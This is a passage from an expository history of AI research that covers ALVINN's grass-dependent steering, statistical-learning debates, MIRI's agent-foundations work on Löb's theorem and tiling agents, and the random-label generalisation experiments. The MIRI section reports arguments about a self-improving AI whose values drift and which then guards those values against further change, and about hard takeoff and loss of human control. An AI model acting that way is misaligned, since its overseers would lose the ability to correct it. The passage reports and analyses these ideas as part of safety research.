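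Sloman argued that any working intelligence must be partly scruffy because its speed is limited, and because contradictions are hard to find and errors hard to undo. A system that has to act in time cannot work everything out afresh, so it stores its conclusions for later use. When a belief turns out to be false, the conclusions drawn from it have already spread through the system, which can only correct them piecemeal as they cause trouble. The mess therefore grows for most of a lifetime, as it would in a robot, and only an infinitely fast brain would avoid it. Sloman suggested that this is one reason people are not immortal, since it is easier to start again with a fairly clean sheet than to keep patching.

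Sloman had debated the matter at a conference in 1989 with Alan Bundy, who was more optimistic about the prospects for neatness. Sloman's argument leaves some room for that optimism, because it concerns what a system accumulates, not the principles it runs on. A library can have thousands of misplaced books and still follow cataloguing rules that fit on a page. But this distinction offers little help with a neural network, since most of what people want to know about it depends on what training has put into it.

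In an essay that *AI Magazine* reprinted in 1991, Minsky wrote that it was "simply a wrong question" to ask which approach was best. Symbolic programs could search through alternatives and keep track of goals within goals, but broke down when a rule did not quite fit. Networks handled approximate matches well, but could not take apart a complicated scene or sentence and remember how the pieces were related. He wanted large systems that contained both, with managing parts that would switch methods when one got stuck.

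Minsky thought the most serious limitation of networks was what he called the Problem of Opacity. What a network has learned is stored in numerical coefficients that nothing outside the network can use. He suspected that the brain has the same problem and works around it by having some parts form rough models of what other parts do, mostly from their outward behavior. These models need only be useful. He did not think designers could or should always avoid opaque components.

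He did expect opacity to limit growth. He thought that a learner that cannot pick out its own concepts cannot easily build new ones from them, and that large uniform networks would therefore eventually stop improving, though perhaps only at a very large size. Later uniform networks, vastly larger than any built in his day, kept improving, so the evidence so far is against his forecast. His remedy for faults has held up better. He expected artificial minds to suffer from obsessions, superstitions and bad generalisations much as people do, and proposed that several parts should supervise each part, with "watchers to watch each watcher". He thus relied more on checks and balances for assurance than on anyone understanding the whole system.

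### Why the van swerved at the bridge

When an expert system made a mistake, its engineers could look up which rules it had used. *Neural Nets Tell Why*, a 1991 magazine article, explained that a neural network keeps no such record because it stores what it has learned as weights rather than rules. Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, encountered this problem on a highway.

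Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, describes ALVINN, a system that steered a converted van. Its network, tiny by later standards, passed a coarse camera image of 960 points through four hidden neurons to 30 output neurons, each representing a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right. It learned by imitating a person who drove for about four minutes. Because a competent driver rarely shows how to recover from a mistake, Pomerleau's software also made 14 shifted and rotated copies of each image, as if the van had strayed, and calculated the right steering for each.

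One such network, trained on two miles of divided highway, drove for about four miles before it reached a bridge with concrete barriers along its edge. There it swerved so badly that the safety driver had to take over.

Pomerleau drew the weights from the image to each hidden neuron as a picture, with light squares for positive weights and dark squares for negative ones. The weights from the upper corners of the image were large, while the centre and bottom had little effect on the network. The upper left corner had always contained grass in the training images. The further left the van was, the bigger the patch of grass looked, so its size was an excellent guide to how far right to steer. There was no grass on the bridge. This was a real case of a network detecting grass when its makers wanted it to detect something else. The network's average steering error more than doubled on test images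 in which a guardrail hid the grass.

The usual remedy at the time was to add random speckle to the training images to keep networks from depending on accidental details. Pomerleau tried it and the steering got worse. The speckle blotted out the thin lane markings but left the large patch of grass visible, so the network depended on the grass even more. Longer training would not have helped much either, because bridges are rare. A network that uses the grass does better on nearly every other image, so its total error stays low even if it fails at every bridge.

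He therefore altered the training images to correct this fault. In three out of four presentations, his program added an object-like patch or changed the brightness of an existing one, usually near the upper corners. The retrained network relied mainly on the line at the left edge of the lane. It crossed the same bridge and drove 21.2 miles without help, a record at the time, before a change in the road's width caused it to fail.

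Some weight pictures were hard to interpret, and none could show how the hidden neurons worked together, so Pomerleau also used what he called sensitivity analysis. He presented the network with roads at many positions and angles, and multiplied each hidden neuron's activity by its weight to the correct steering output. This measured how much the neuron helped or hindered the right answer. Two of the four neurons in one network seemed to hinder it almost everywhere. When he repeated the calculation for a wrong output, he found that they suppressed wrong directions. The method also showed that a network trained without any left turns would fail at one, which would have been hard to tell from its weights.

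Pomerleau claimed that neural networks "are not just black boxes", and for ALVINN he had good evidence. Reading the weights explained the fault and led to a repair that worked. But the fault had been found in a road test, and his analysis did not prevent the next failure, when the road changed width. ALVINN also had about four thousand weights, and its task varied in two convenient ways, the position and the angle of the road. Pomerleau acknowledged that such dimensions might be harder to find for speech or handwriting. Shultz and Elman wrote in 1993 that weight diagrams occasionally gave insight, but that their most notable features were usually their complexity and their variation between networks trained on the same problem. In a 2016 interview for Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, Pomerleau called his system "a poor man's version" of the networks then in use.

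### What the neats had won

In the second edition of their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2003), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote that AI researchers had come to build on existing theories more often than they proposed new ones, and to support their claims with theorems or careful experiments instead of intuition. They noted that some people called this change the victory of the neats.

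Speech recognition is a good example. In the 1970s researchers had tried many architectures stocked with hand-written knowledge about sounds and grammar. The approach that displaced them treats recognition as a problem in probability. Given a recording *A*, the program looks for the words *W* that make this product as large as possible:

P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, and the second is the probability that anyone would say those words. If a recording fits "recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" equally well, the second factor determines the choice. The first factor came from a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a sequence of unseen states, each of which tends to produce certain sounds and to lead to certain other states. Engineers now estimated the numbers in these models from many hours of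 recordings instead of writing them down themselves.

Optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best values for a set of quantities, supplied the methods for such estimates. It also helped put neural networks out of fashion for a time. The support vector machine, which became popular in the 1990s, separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Standard procedures are guaranteed to find the single best solution to this problem, while back-propagation had no such guarantee for neural networks.

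Shared tests determined which methods survived. From the late 1980s DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, had competing speech groups train their programs on the same recordings, then scored the programs on recordings not used in training. Cohen had doubted the value of such tests, arguing that benchmarks would produce more demonstrations but not more hypotheses, though he admitted that he was overstating the case.

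The winning methods therefore differed from what the neats of 1981 had wanted. Nilsson had wanted knowledge stated in a language like logic, where a person could read it, but a speech recogniser kept most of its knowledge in tables of estimated probabilities. It was neat in the mathematics of its model and in the procedure for fitting it. Researchers could use the method without believing that speech has a short description. Neats had won much of the argument over method, though the work also involved a good deal of testing that a scruffy could approve of, and the question of structure remained open. Russell and Norvig wrote that both approaches mattered and that a new scruffy idea might yet upset the field, and they revised their verdict in 2021.

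### Is accurate prediction understanding?

Cohen had wanted people to be able to predict what a system would do. The shared tests instead measured how accurate the system's own predictions were. A program can forecast the weather accurately even if nobody can predict when it will fail. Statisticians were having a closely related argument.

In "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001), the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman estimated that about 98% of statisticians assumed a fairly simple equation had produced their data, fitted its coefficients, and drew their conclusions from them. The rest treated the process behind the data as unknown and looked for any procedure that would predict new cases well. Breiman, who had spent years as a consultant, sided with the minority. He argued that when a simple model fits badly, its clear conclusions describe the model rather than nature.

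One of Breiman's examples used records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 measurements for each. A doctor had used a conventional analysis to pick out the four measurements that mattered most for survival. Bradley Efron and Persi Diaconis later repeated a similar selection on 500 random resamplings of the patients, and none of the four was selected in more than 60% of them. Breiman then applied his own method, the random forest, which grows many decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their votes. It misclassified 12.3% of patients, compared with 17.4% for a conventional model. He also scrambled one measurement at a time to see how much worse the predictions became, and found that either of two measurements could supply nearly all the predictive power.

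Breiman gave random forests top marks for prediction and an F for interpretability, but he maintained that an accurate black box, examined in this way, gives more reliable information than a readable model that predicts less well. He also noted that many different models often fit the same data about equally well but differ in which factors appear to matter. This makes it hard to learn about the world by reading a single model. Shultz and Elman had encountered a similar problem when they compared weight diagrams.

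Efron replied that the paper looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". David Cox, a leading British statistician, raised an objection that matters more for assurance. People often want predictions for conditions quite different from those in which the data arose, such as the effect on cancer rates of using fewer medical X-rays. Accuracy on held-out cases from the original conditions is then weak evidence that the predictions will be right, as it was for ALVINN, which was accurate only when there was grass.

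The linguist Noam Chomsky took a harder line at a symposium at MIT in 2011. He said that statistical work on language counted a good approximation to unanalysed data as success, a notion he called new in the history of science. In his view, science looks for the principles that explain the data. Norvig, by then director of research at Google, answered in an essay, "On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning", whose title borrows from Breiman.

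Part of the dispute went back to 1957, when Chomsky had contrasted "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse. No one had ever said either, he argued, so a statistical model would have to treat them as equally remote from English, although the first is grammatical and the second is not. This is true of a model that only counts pairs of words. Norvig cited work by Fernando Pereira, whose model first assigns a word to hidden classes *c*, which it learns from text, and then predicts the next word from the class:

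P(next word | word) = Σ P(*c* | word) × P(next word | *c*)

where the sum runs over all the classes. Such a model can give a sensible probability to a pair it has never seen, because it has seen similar words together. After training on newspaper text, it made Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times more probable than the reversed one. That disposes of the argument from 1957, although it does not explain why English has the word order it does, which is what Chomsky wanted from a theory.

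Norvig granted that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters by inspecting them one at a time, but he thought people could still learn from where it succeeds and fails, and from how it improves with more data. He also doubted that the kind of explanation Chomsky wanted existed. He thought languages result from accidents of biology and history rather than from a few settings of an ideal grammar, so a probabilistic model with a great many parameters may be the right kind of theory for them. If so, language is a problem of Marr's second type, whose simplest description is the interaction of all the processes involved. Chomsky had no compact theory that could match the statistical models on ordinary text, but Marr had pointed out that the lack of a compact theory is poor evidence that none exists.

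## 2001 to 2020: early safety researchers ask for theory before construction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, wanted a theory of intelligence because he expected that anyone who built an advanced AI without one would lose control of it. Chomsky had wanted a theory of language for a different reason, which was that he thought science should explain things. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design an AI would need to be "Friendly", his term for reliably benevolent. He was still in a hurry to start programming when he wrote it.

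Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind in late 2002. In a 2008 blog post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled looking back at his 1997 AI designs and realising that, to the extent they made sense at all, they would have been fatal. He decided that he should have refused to go on until he knew "positively that the ground is safe". He lost some standing as a result. AI researchers respected people who had code, or who would write it once they had funding, but they had no recognised role for someone who planned to build a general AI and was still working out what he needed to know first.

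### The argument from self-modification

Yudkowsky spread his reasoning over many posts. *What I Think, If Not Why*, also from 2008, lists his positions without defending them, and the main argument in it runs as follows:

1. An AI that becomes good enough at designing AI will improve itself, and each improvement will help it find others.
2. To stay safe, it must keep its goals through a very large number of changes to its own program.
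3. Testing cannot assure anyone that it will.
4. Its builders therefore need a theory of how it works that is deep enough to guarantee that the goals survive.

He wanted a guarantee that would last through "a billion sequential self-modifications". A little arithmetic shows why ordinary reliability would not be enough. Suppose each change has one chance in a billion of corrupting the goals, independently of the others. The chance that the goals survive a billion changes is then

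(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 0.37

To raise this to 99%, the risk from each change must fall to about one in a hundred billion. To confirm that rate by trial with 95% confidence, an engineer would have to watch some 300 billion changes without seeing a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real conditions, and Yudkowsky thought that the behaviour of a weak AI revealed little about the values it would have once it was strong. He added that a single mistake might kill everyone who could correct it.

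The guarantee he had in mind concerned the AI's internal criterion for choosing actions, since no one could prove that events in the outside world would turn out well. Builders with only shallow insight would get an AI that made haphazard improvements to itself while its values drifted. Eventually it would be clever enough to protect its values from further change, and would keep whatever values it had at that point.

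The argument depends heavily on how fast and how far an AI can improve itself. One commenter pointed out that a program could learn to speed up a common kind of loop, apply the trick to its own code, and then have nothing more to gain. Yudkowsky had already made that point about compilers, which translate code for a machine to run, but he believed an AI able to do AI research would be different. He also thought the argument would hold if the process took two years instead of a week, since even in a week a processor can perform about 10¹⁵ operations in sequence.

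Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, made a more practical objection in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He wrote that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design for an AI would probably miss important things. He also expected solving the safety problem to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the careful group would not be the first to build one. Another commenter replied that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. That is sound advice for a group that can decide when everyone starts, but Legg was describing a race in which others would not wait.

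### "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence"

In December 2008 Yudkowsky published an essay, "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", which begins with a man who admires neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky replied that ignorance is a fact about the person who has it, so it cannot be what makes a network work well. He added that anyone who did build an AI without understanding how it worked would have no grounds for predicting that it would do anything good.

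The essay lists five plans for avoiding the need to understand intelligence: buying a supercomputer as fast as the brain and running the best neural network on it, waiting for the internet to wake up, entering a vast number of common-sense facts, copying a brain piece by piece, and rerunning evolution. Yudkowsky conceded that copying a brain or rerunning evolution would eventually work, though evolution might require a computer the size of the Moon. He did not concede this about running a neural network on a supercomputer, which is close to what AI companies later did.

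The plan behind Cyc was to give it common-sense facts, and he was as dismissive of that plan as he was of neural networks. *What I Think, If Not Why* compares the Cyc approach to tape-recording English sentences and describes intelligence as the ability to learn many things rather than knowing many things. In his view, the obvious complaint about logical AI was that its builders could not explain step by step how their deductions would add up to intelligence. He thought the connectionists had listed its other faults for years but could not make this complaint because it applied equally to them.

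Yudkowsky was therefore neat on all three questions, but he wanted a theory of learning and choosing, which was not the kind Nilsson had wanted. His example of a deep insight was the Bayesian network, a diagram of which things influence which, with probabilities attached. A program can use such diagrams to look for causes in any subject, whereas a fact about restaurants helps it reason only about restaurants.

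Robin Hanson, an economist who had been debating him for weeks, doubted that there were enough such insights, replying that some systems are "a mass of details" and that to master them you have to master the details. He distinguished an AI's architecture (its most general design) from its content (the many small things it has picked up). If twenty insights each doubled a system's power, they would multiply it by about a million (2²⁰), which he considered nowhere near enough. From what he had seen, AI researchers kept rearranging a few architectural ideas in systems that had far too little content.

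Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in reasonable time, which adds a time limit to Marr's problem. In the essay, he expects insight because stars, chemistry and life all seemed mysterious before scientists understood them. He has kept to this reasoning. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the website of his later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives four reasons to think intelligence can be understood, and the first is the poor record of such claims of mystery. But a list of mysteries that science solved leaves out failures like that of Abelson's anthropologists, who expected the rest of culture to be as orderly as kinship terms.

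When the essay was later reposted for discussion, a reader objected that people can build things they don't understand, because machine learning routinely produces programs that nobody understands and that outperform the alternatives. He was right, and the success of large neural networks has made his point much stronger. Understanding doesn't have to come before construction. But his objection doesn't answer Yudkowsky's complaint that the builder of such a system cannot predict what it will do. Pomerleau's van had shown years earlier that a network could outperform the alternatives and still fail when it came to a bridge.

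### Goertzel asks for the argument

The best-known reply came from Ben Goertzel, a former colleague who was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He had held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, though he directed only his own project there. Readers of his blog had told him that working on AGI without a proof of safety amounted to killing everybody. Goertzel (2010) wrote in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had published on the subject and found no clear argument for that conclusion.

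So he put the argument together himself. The version that IEET, a futurist institute, republished has four premises. The first is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. The second is that human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon drift away from them. The third is that once an AI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" of rapid self-improvement is fairly likely. The fourth is that a hard takeoff from any design not proved Friendly will probably end badly for humans.

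Goertzel accepted that the conclusion followed from the premises, and found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. He doubted the other premises. He took the great changes in human values over history as a sign that those values are robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He had no firm view on how such a takeoff would end, because that would depend on features of the AI that researchers had yet to discover by experimenting with early AIs.

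He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a physical machine depends on assumptions about physics, which scientists sometimes revise. Nobody knows how to turn "safety" or "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. He suspected that any highly intelligent system running on a realistic amount of computing power must be somewhat unpredictable. He wrote that his own design, GOLEM, came closer to being provably safe than anything the institute had made public, but it needed far too much computation to build.

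The point about physics is the weakest of these, because engineers accept similar assumptions whenever they rely on a calculation, and Yudkowsky was asking for a guarantee about the AI's internal criterion. The difficulty of defining the goal is more serious, since a proof that a goal will survive a billion changes is useful only if the goal is good. Yudkowsky agreed that no sentence like "make people happy" would be an adequate goal. He proposed that the AI should work out what humanity as a whole would want after full reflection. Goertzel considered this idea good science fiction and "incredibly infeasible".

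Goertzel planned to build modest systems, such as artificial toddlers, game characters and robot maids, and study their ethics along with their thinking. Researchers would form a theory from the results, and people would then decide together whether to go further, pause, or build a sort of AI nanny to watch over the rest. He wanted a theory as much as the neats did, but expected to get it by experiment, much as Abelson had advised starting from the scruffy side. The plan is sensible if researchers can use early systems to anticipate what later ones will do, but the experiments come too late if a takeoff can begin before the theory is ready. The disagreement about method was therefore largely about how fast AI would advance.

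Goertzel's complaint about the missing argument was fair in 2010. In 2014 Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whom Goertzel had named as not accepting the Scary Idea, published a book-length case for taking the danger very seriously. Goertzel (2015) examined the book in a long review article, *Superintelligence*, and remained a critic.

### Löb's theorem and the untrustworthy twin

Meanwhile the institute had begun to look for the theory Yudkowsky wanted. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, sets out the research programme, which uses mathematics to study idealised reasoning agents. One of its topics is "Vingean reflection", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not imagine what a mind cleverer than his own would do. An AI that builds a better successor likewise cannot foresee the successor's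 decisions, so it has to trust them on general grounds. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to such trust, which comes from a theorem the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

Let T be a formal system strong enough for arithmetic, and let □P mean "T can prove P". Löb's theorem states:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

Löb's theorem implies that a sound system can prove "if this system can prove P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove, so it cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

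The proof needs three ordinary facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb Conditions. If T proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. T can prove that any provable statement is provably provable. And T can prove that whenever A → B and A are both provable, so is B. The proof also uses a method of Kurt Gödel's for making sentences that refer to themselves, which supplies a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". It then takes five steps:

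1. Suppose T proves □P → P.
2. A proof of L gives a proof of □L → P, because that is what L amounts to. It also gives a proof of □L. Together these give a proof of P, so T proves □L → □P.
3. Combining this with the supposition, T proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
5. T therefore proves □L, and by step 3 it proves P.

Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam and acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe, meaning that it won't flood the town downstream. The program can hand the job to a faster one that reasons in T and follows the same rule, but handing over is also an action, so it must first prove that this is safe. It cannot check the new program's actions one at a time, because it cannot predict them. It could try to argue instead that the new program will open a gate only after proving in T that this is safe, that whatever T proves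 safe is safe, and that the town will therefore stay dry.

The problem is the middle claim, which states that □(action *a* is safe) → (action *a* is safe), for every action *a*. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. If T could prove it for every action, T would also prove that opening every gate during a flood is safe. The controller therefore has no general grounds for trusting its successor, even if the successor is an exact copy of itself.

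An agent can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker formal system. If the agent reasons in T plus the principle that whatever T proves is true, it can approve programs that use plain T. But those programs can approve only successors that use still weaker systems. An agent could start with a billion such principles and give up one at each replacement, but its formal system would then get weaker each time it tried to become more intelligent.

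The mathematician Nik Weaver addressed the same difficulty in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He noted that one can avoid it by letting the successor only help prove theorems, not act, or by limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. The problem is much harder if the successor must act, and for that case he offered a solution that uses a nonstandard notion of what a reasoner may assert.

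### Ways around the obstacle

*Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems, describes a flawed patch called "Marcello's Waterfall", Herreshoff's construction that lets an agent trust later versions of itself. An agent whose goal is to press a button eventually can put it off until tomorrow because it believes its future self will press it. It reasons the same way each day, so the button is never pressed. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes the general pattern, in which the strongest patches lead to contradictions and weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination.

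One of the better solutions is Benya Fallenstein's parametric (or model) polymorphism, in which the formal system contains an unspecified whole number *κ*. When a successor proves something about *κ*, the agent may accept the same thing about *κ* − 1. Every generation uses the same system, and none procrastinates. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, collected reviews of the institute's papers, including one paper that implemented this kind of reflection in HOL, a program for checking proofs. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) showed that certain proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves if their environment has a particular causal structure. Researchers call this "tiling" because the same design repeats over time, like tiles across a floor.

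*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* gives a solution in which an agent X accepts a successor Y only if arithmetic proves that, for every number of steps *n*, if X can't lose within *n* steps then neither can Y. X accepts itself, since the condition is then trivial. If arithmetic is sound, we can also see from outside that X never loses. X can't lose within one step by construction, so neither can any Y that it accepts. X therefore can't lose within two steps, since any successor it hands over to is safe for one more, and the same argument extends to any number of steps. The solution works because X has to prove only that Y is no worse than X, rather than that Y is safe.

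In 2013 the philosopher Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as any practical AI presumably would. This removed the obstacle but did not show that such agents trust their successors, and the first positive results came twelve years later. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance. If such an agent settles its whole plan in one calculation, it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because some plan without rewriting has the same outward effects and their theorem assumes that only those effects matter. The result is rather empty, as they admit, because an agent that has decided everything beforehand has no later self to trust.

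Agents that make one decision at a time are more realistic, but their separate choices can combine to leave them worse off. Suppose an agent must choose a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice was red with probability *q*, red is worth 5*q* dollars and green is worth 10(1 − *q*). It will choose red whenever *q* is above two thirds, even though green both times pays the most. Demski and colleagues proved a tiling result for these agents by assuming that such cases don't occur. They called this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and then looked for narrower ones. They wrote that tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before they give significant practical advice.

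The mathematics has also been used elsewhere. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* found that the usual logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent when their agents can reason about themselves, and proposed two that do not. Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would then make both cooperate. This meets the condition in Löb's theorem, so both do cooperate. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that Andrew Critch had published a version that works for programs with limited time to search for proofs.

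None of this has made an actual AI system safer. Neural networks do not choose actions by proving theorems, and nobody has built a powerful AI that does. Defenders answer that the work was meant to clear up confusions about reasoning, planning and self-knowledge, and that an ideal agent is the easiest place to begin. Starting a science with a simplified case is reasonable, as Galileo did when he studied falling bodies without air resistance, but it was unclear whether this approach would produce anything in time.

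### What the institute concluded

By 2017 MIRI's leaders had shifted their main hopes to a new, largely secret project to find foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains neural networks. They wanted to build AI that people could understand from the start, with parts of cognition that would be "very transparent as cognition".

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares, by then the institute's executive director, reported that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the work.

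This verdict did not cover the mathematics of Löb's theorem, and an employee said publicly that agent foundations research was continuing. MIRI highlighted two recent examples. In Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on how one divides up a situation. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism concerns reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false.

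Most of the failed project remained secret, so outsiders cannot tell which of Soares's explanations is right, and the failure is weak evidence about whether a theory of intelligence exists. It is better evidence about the method of seeking theory before construction, because a small, well-funded group that believed in this method tried and failed to find enough theory to build on, while other people's neural networks kept improving. Even after this failure, Soares and Yudkowsky remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the alternatives, including prosaic alignment, which tries to align AI made with existing machine-learning methods.

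Demski's group still wants theorems about trust between successive agents, but some sympathisers doubt that the Löbian problem needs solving. A reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with the tiling research, suggested keeping the learning procedure fixed and letting only the AI it produces become more powerful. The system would then never have to approve a replacement for its own deepest principles, much as in Weaver's suggestion about restricted code. That would avoid the Löbian problem, but people would still have to find out what goals the AI had learned from the fixed procedure.

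## 2012 to 2023: networks that work without a theory, and alignment by experiment

In 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won the main annual contest in image recognition. Contestants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training their programs on more than a million labelled examples from a collection called ImageNet. With five guesses for each photograph, the winning network missed about 15% of them, while the runner-up missed about 26%. Within a few years "deep" networks, meaning networks with many layers, had also displaced older methods in speech recognition and translation.

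Neither neats nor scruffies had expected a network like Toronto's. Scruffies thought intelligence would need many different specialised parts and a lot of hand-made knowledge, but this network was fairly uniform and learned by one short procedure. Neats could admire the procedure, but they had no theory of why it worked so well. The network had about 60 million weights and only 1.2 million training pictures, and statisticians had long warned that such a flexible model would memorise its examples and learn nothing useful from them.

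### Fitting labels that mean nothing

The warning comes from statistical learning theory, which relates a model's performance on its training examples to its performance on new ones. Many of its results have this form:

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + an allowance for flexibility

The allowance grows with the range of patterns the model could have fitted, because a perfect score on the training examples proves very little if the model could have fitted almost anything. A defender of deep networks could reply that these networks are less flexible than their size suggests.

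Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this defence in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took ImageNet and a smaller collection, CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, so a lorry might be labelled "frog". The labels no longer had any connection to the pictures, so a network could get the training examples right only by memorising them. They kept the networks, the training procedure and its settings the same.

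| Network and pictures | Training labels | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

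After training on random labels, the networks did about as well on new pictures as guessing would, 10% on CIFAR10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, which is no surprise. The training results are surprising, because Zhang and colleagues had expected training to stall or slow down a great deal, and it took at most a few times longer. The networks could even memorise labels for pictures made of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks learned what they could from the true ones and memorised the random ones.

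This defeats the usual measures of flexibility. One of them, Rademacher complexity, gives each of *n* examples a random label *σ* of +1 or −1 and asks how closely the best model *h* in a family can match those labels:

average over random *σ* of [ max over *h* of (1/*n*) Σ *σ*ᵢ *h*(*x*ᵢ) ]

A value near 0 means that the family can hardly fit random labels, and a value near 1 means that it can fit any of them. The random-labels experiment comes close to measuring this value directly, and for these networks it is about 1. With a value that high, the theory sets no limit on the error rate on new cases. Another approach, uniform stability, measures how much a trained model can change when one example is replaced. It depends on the training procedure and not on the labels, so it cannot distinguish the network that scores 86% from the one that scores 10%.

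Engineers also used regularisers, which are precautions against memorising, such as penalising large weights or training on randomly cropped pictures. These helped, but they do not explain the networks' success. Without them, accuracy on new ImageNet pictures fell from about 78% to 60%, still about 600 times better than guessing. With two of them in use, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels. The small AlexNet, however, could not fit random labels under a penalty on large weights.

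Memorising on this scale does not even require a deep network. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2*n* + *d* weights can give any labels whatever to *n* different examples of *d* numbers each:

1. Use *d* weights to reduce each example to a single number, chosen so that no two examples get the same one, and put the examples in order.
2. Give the network *n* hidden neurons with rising thresholds, so that the lowest example activates only the first neuron, the next activates the first two, and so on.
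3. Set the first neuron's output weight so that the lowest example gets its label. Then set the second neuron's weight to correct the next example. This cannot disturb the first example, which does not activate the second neuron. Continue to the end.

For the CIFAR10 pictures this takes about 102,000 weights, and the small Inception network had 1.6 million.

A network that can memorise everything therefore finds patterns that carry over to new pictures when such patterns exist. Training might favour simple solutions, but small weights, one measure of simplicity, explain at most part of this result. For linear models, gradient descent that starts from zero does settle on the perfect fit with the smallest weights, as measured by the sum of their squares. But when Zhang and colleagues prepared pictures of handwritten digits in a better way, this measure rose (its square root went from about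 220 to 390) while the error on new digits halved. Mathematicians have since worked out simple cases in which memorising noise does little harm. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the matter as a puzzle, on the grounds that networks that were effectively simple, as the classical account needs them to be, would have failed to fit the random labels.

A network that has memorised a million random labels cannot have a description much shorter than the list of labels. A network that classifies new pictures correctly must have found some regularities, so it may have a shorter description. Both networks have the same design and training procedure, so someone who knew only those could not tell which was which.

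### Alchemy

A year later, Benjamin Recht of Berkeley, one of the researchers behind the random-labels experiment, helped start a public quarrel about such gaps. In December 2017 he and Ali Rahimi of Google received the Test of Time award for an earlier paper at NIPS, the leading machine-learning conference. The trade publication Synced (2017) reported the most provocative line of Rahimi's acceptance speech, "Machine learning has become alchemy."

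Rahimi accepted that the methods could work. Alchemists had made real advances in metallurgy, dyeing and glass, although they also thought they could turn lead into gold. He thought the assurance a system needed depended on its use, so alchemy was good enough for sharing photographs, but systems that affected health care and public debate needed something better. He and Recht also passed on a complaint from an engineer whose network broke after another team changed how some of the underlying software rounded numbers. When the network was retrained, its error rate rose from less than 25% to nearly 100%.

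His main example was batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google had introduced in 2015. Training handles examples in small batches. For each neuron, the method takes the signals *x* that a batch produces, subtracts their mean *μ* and divides by their standard deviation *s*. It then rescales the result with two numbers, *γ* and *β*, that the network learns:

*y* = *γ* (*x* − *μ*) / *s* + *β*

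Signals of 2, 4, 6 and 8, for example, become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 before the rescaling. Networks trained much faster with this method, and almost everyone adopted it. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that each layer has to learn from signals whose distribution shifts as the earlier layers change, and that their method reduces this "internal covariate shift". Rahimi complained that researchers repeated the explanation without evidence for it.

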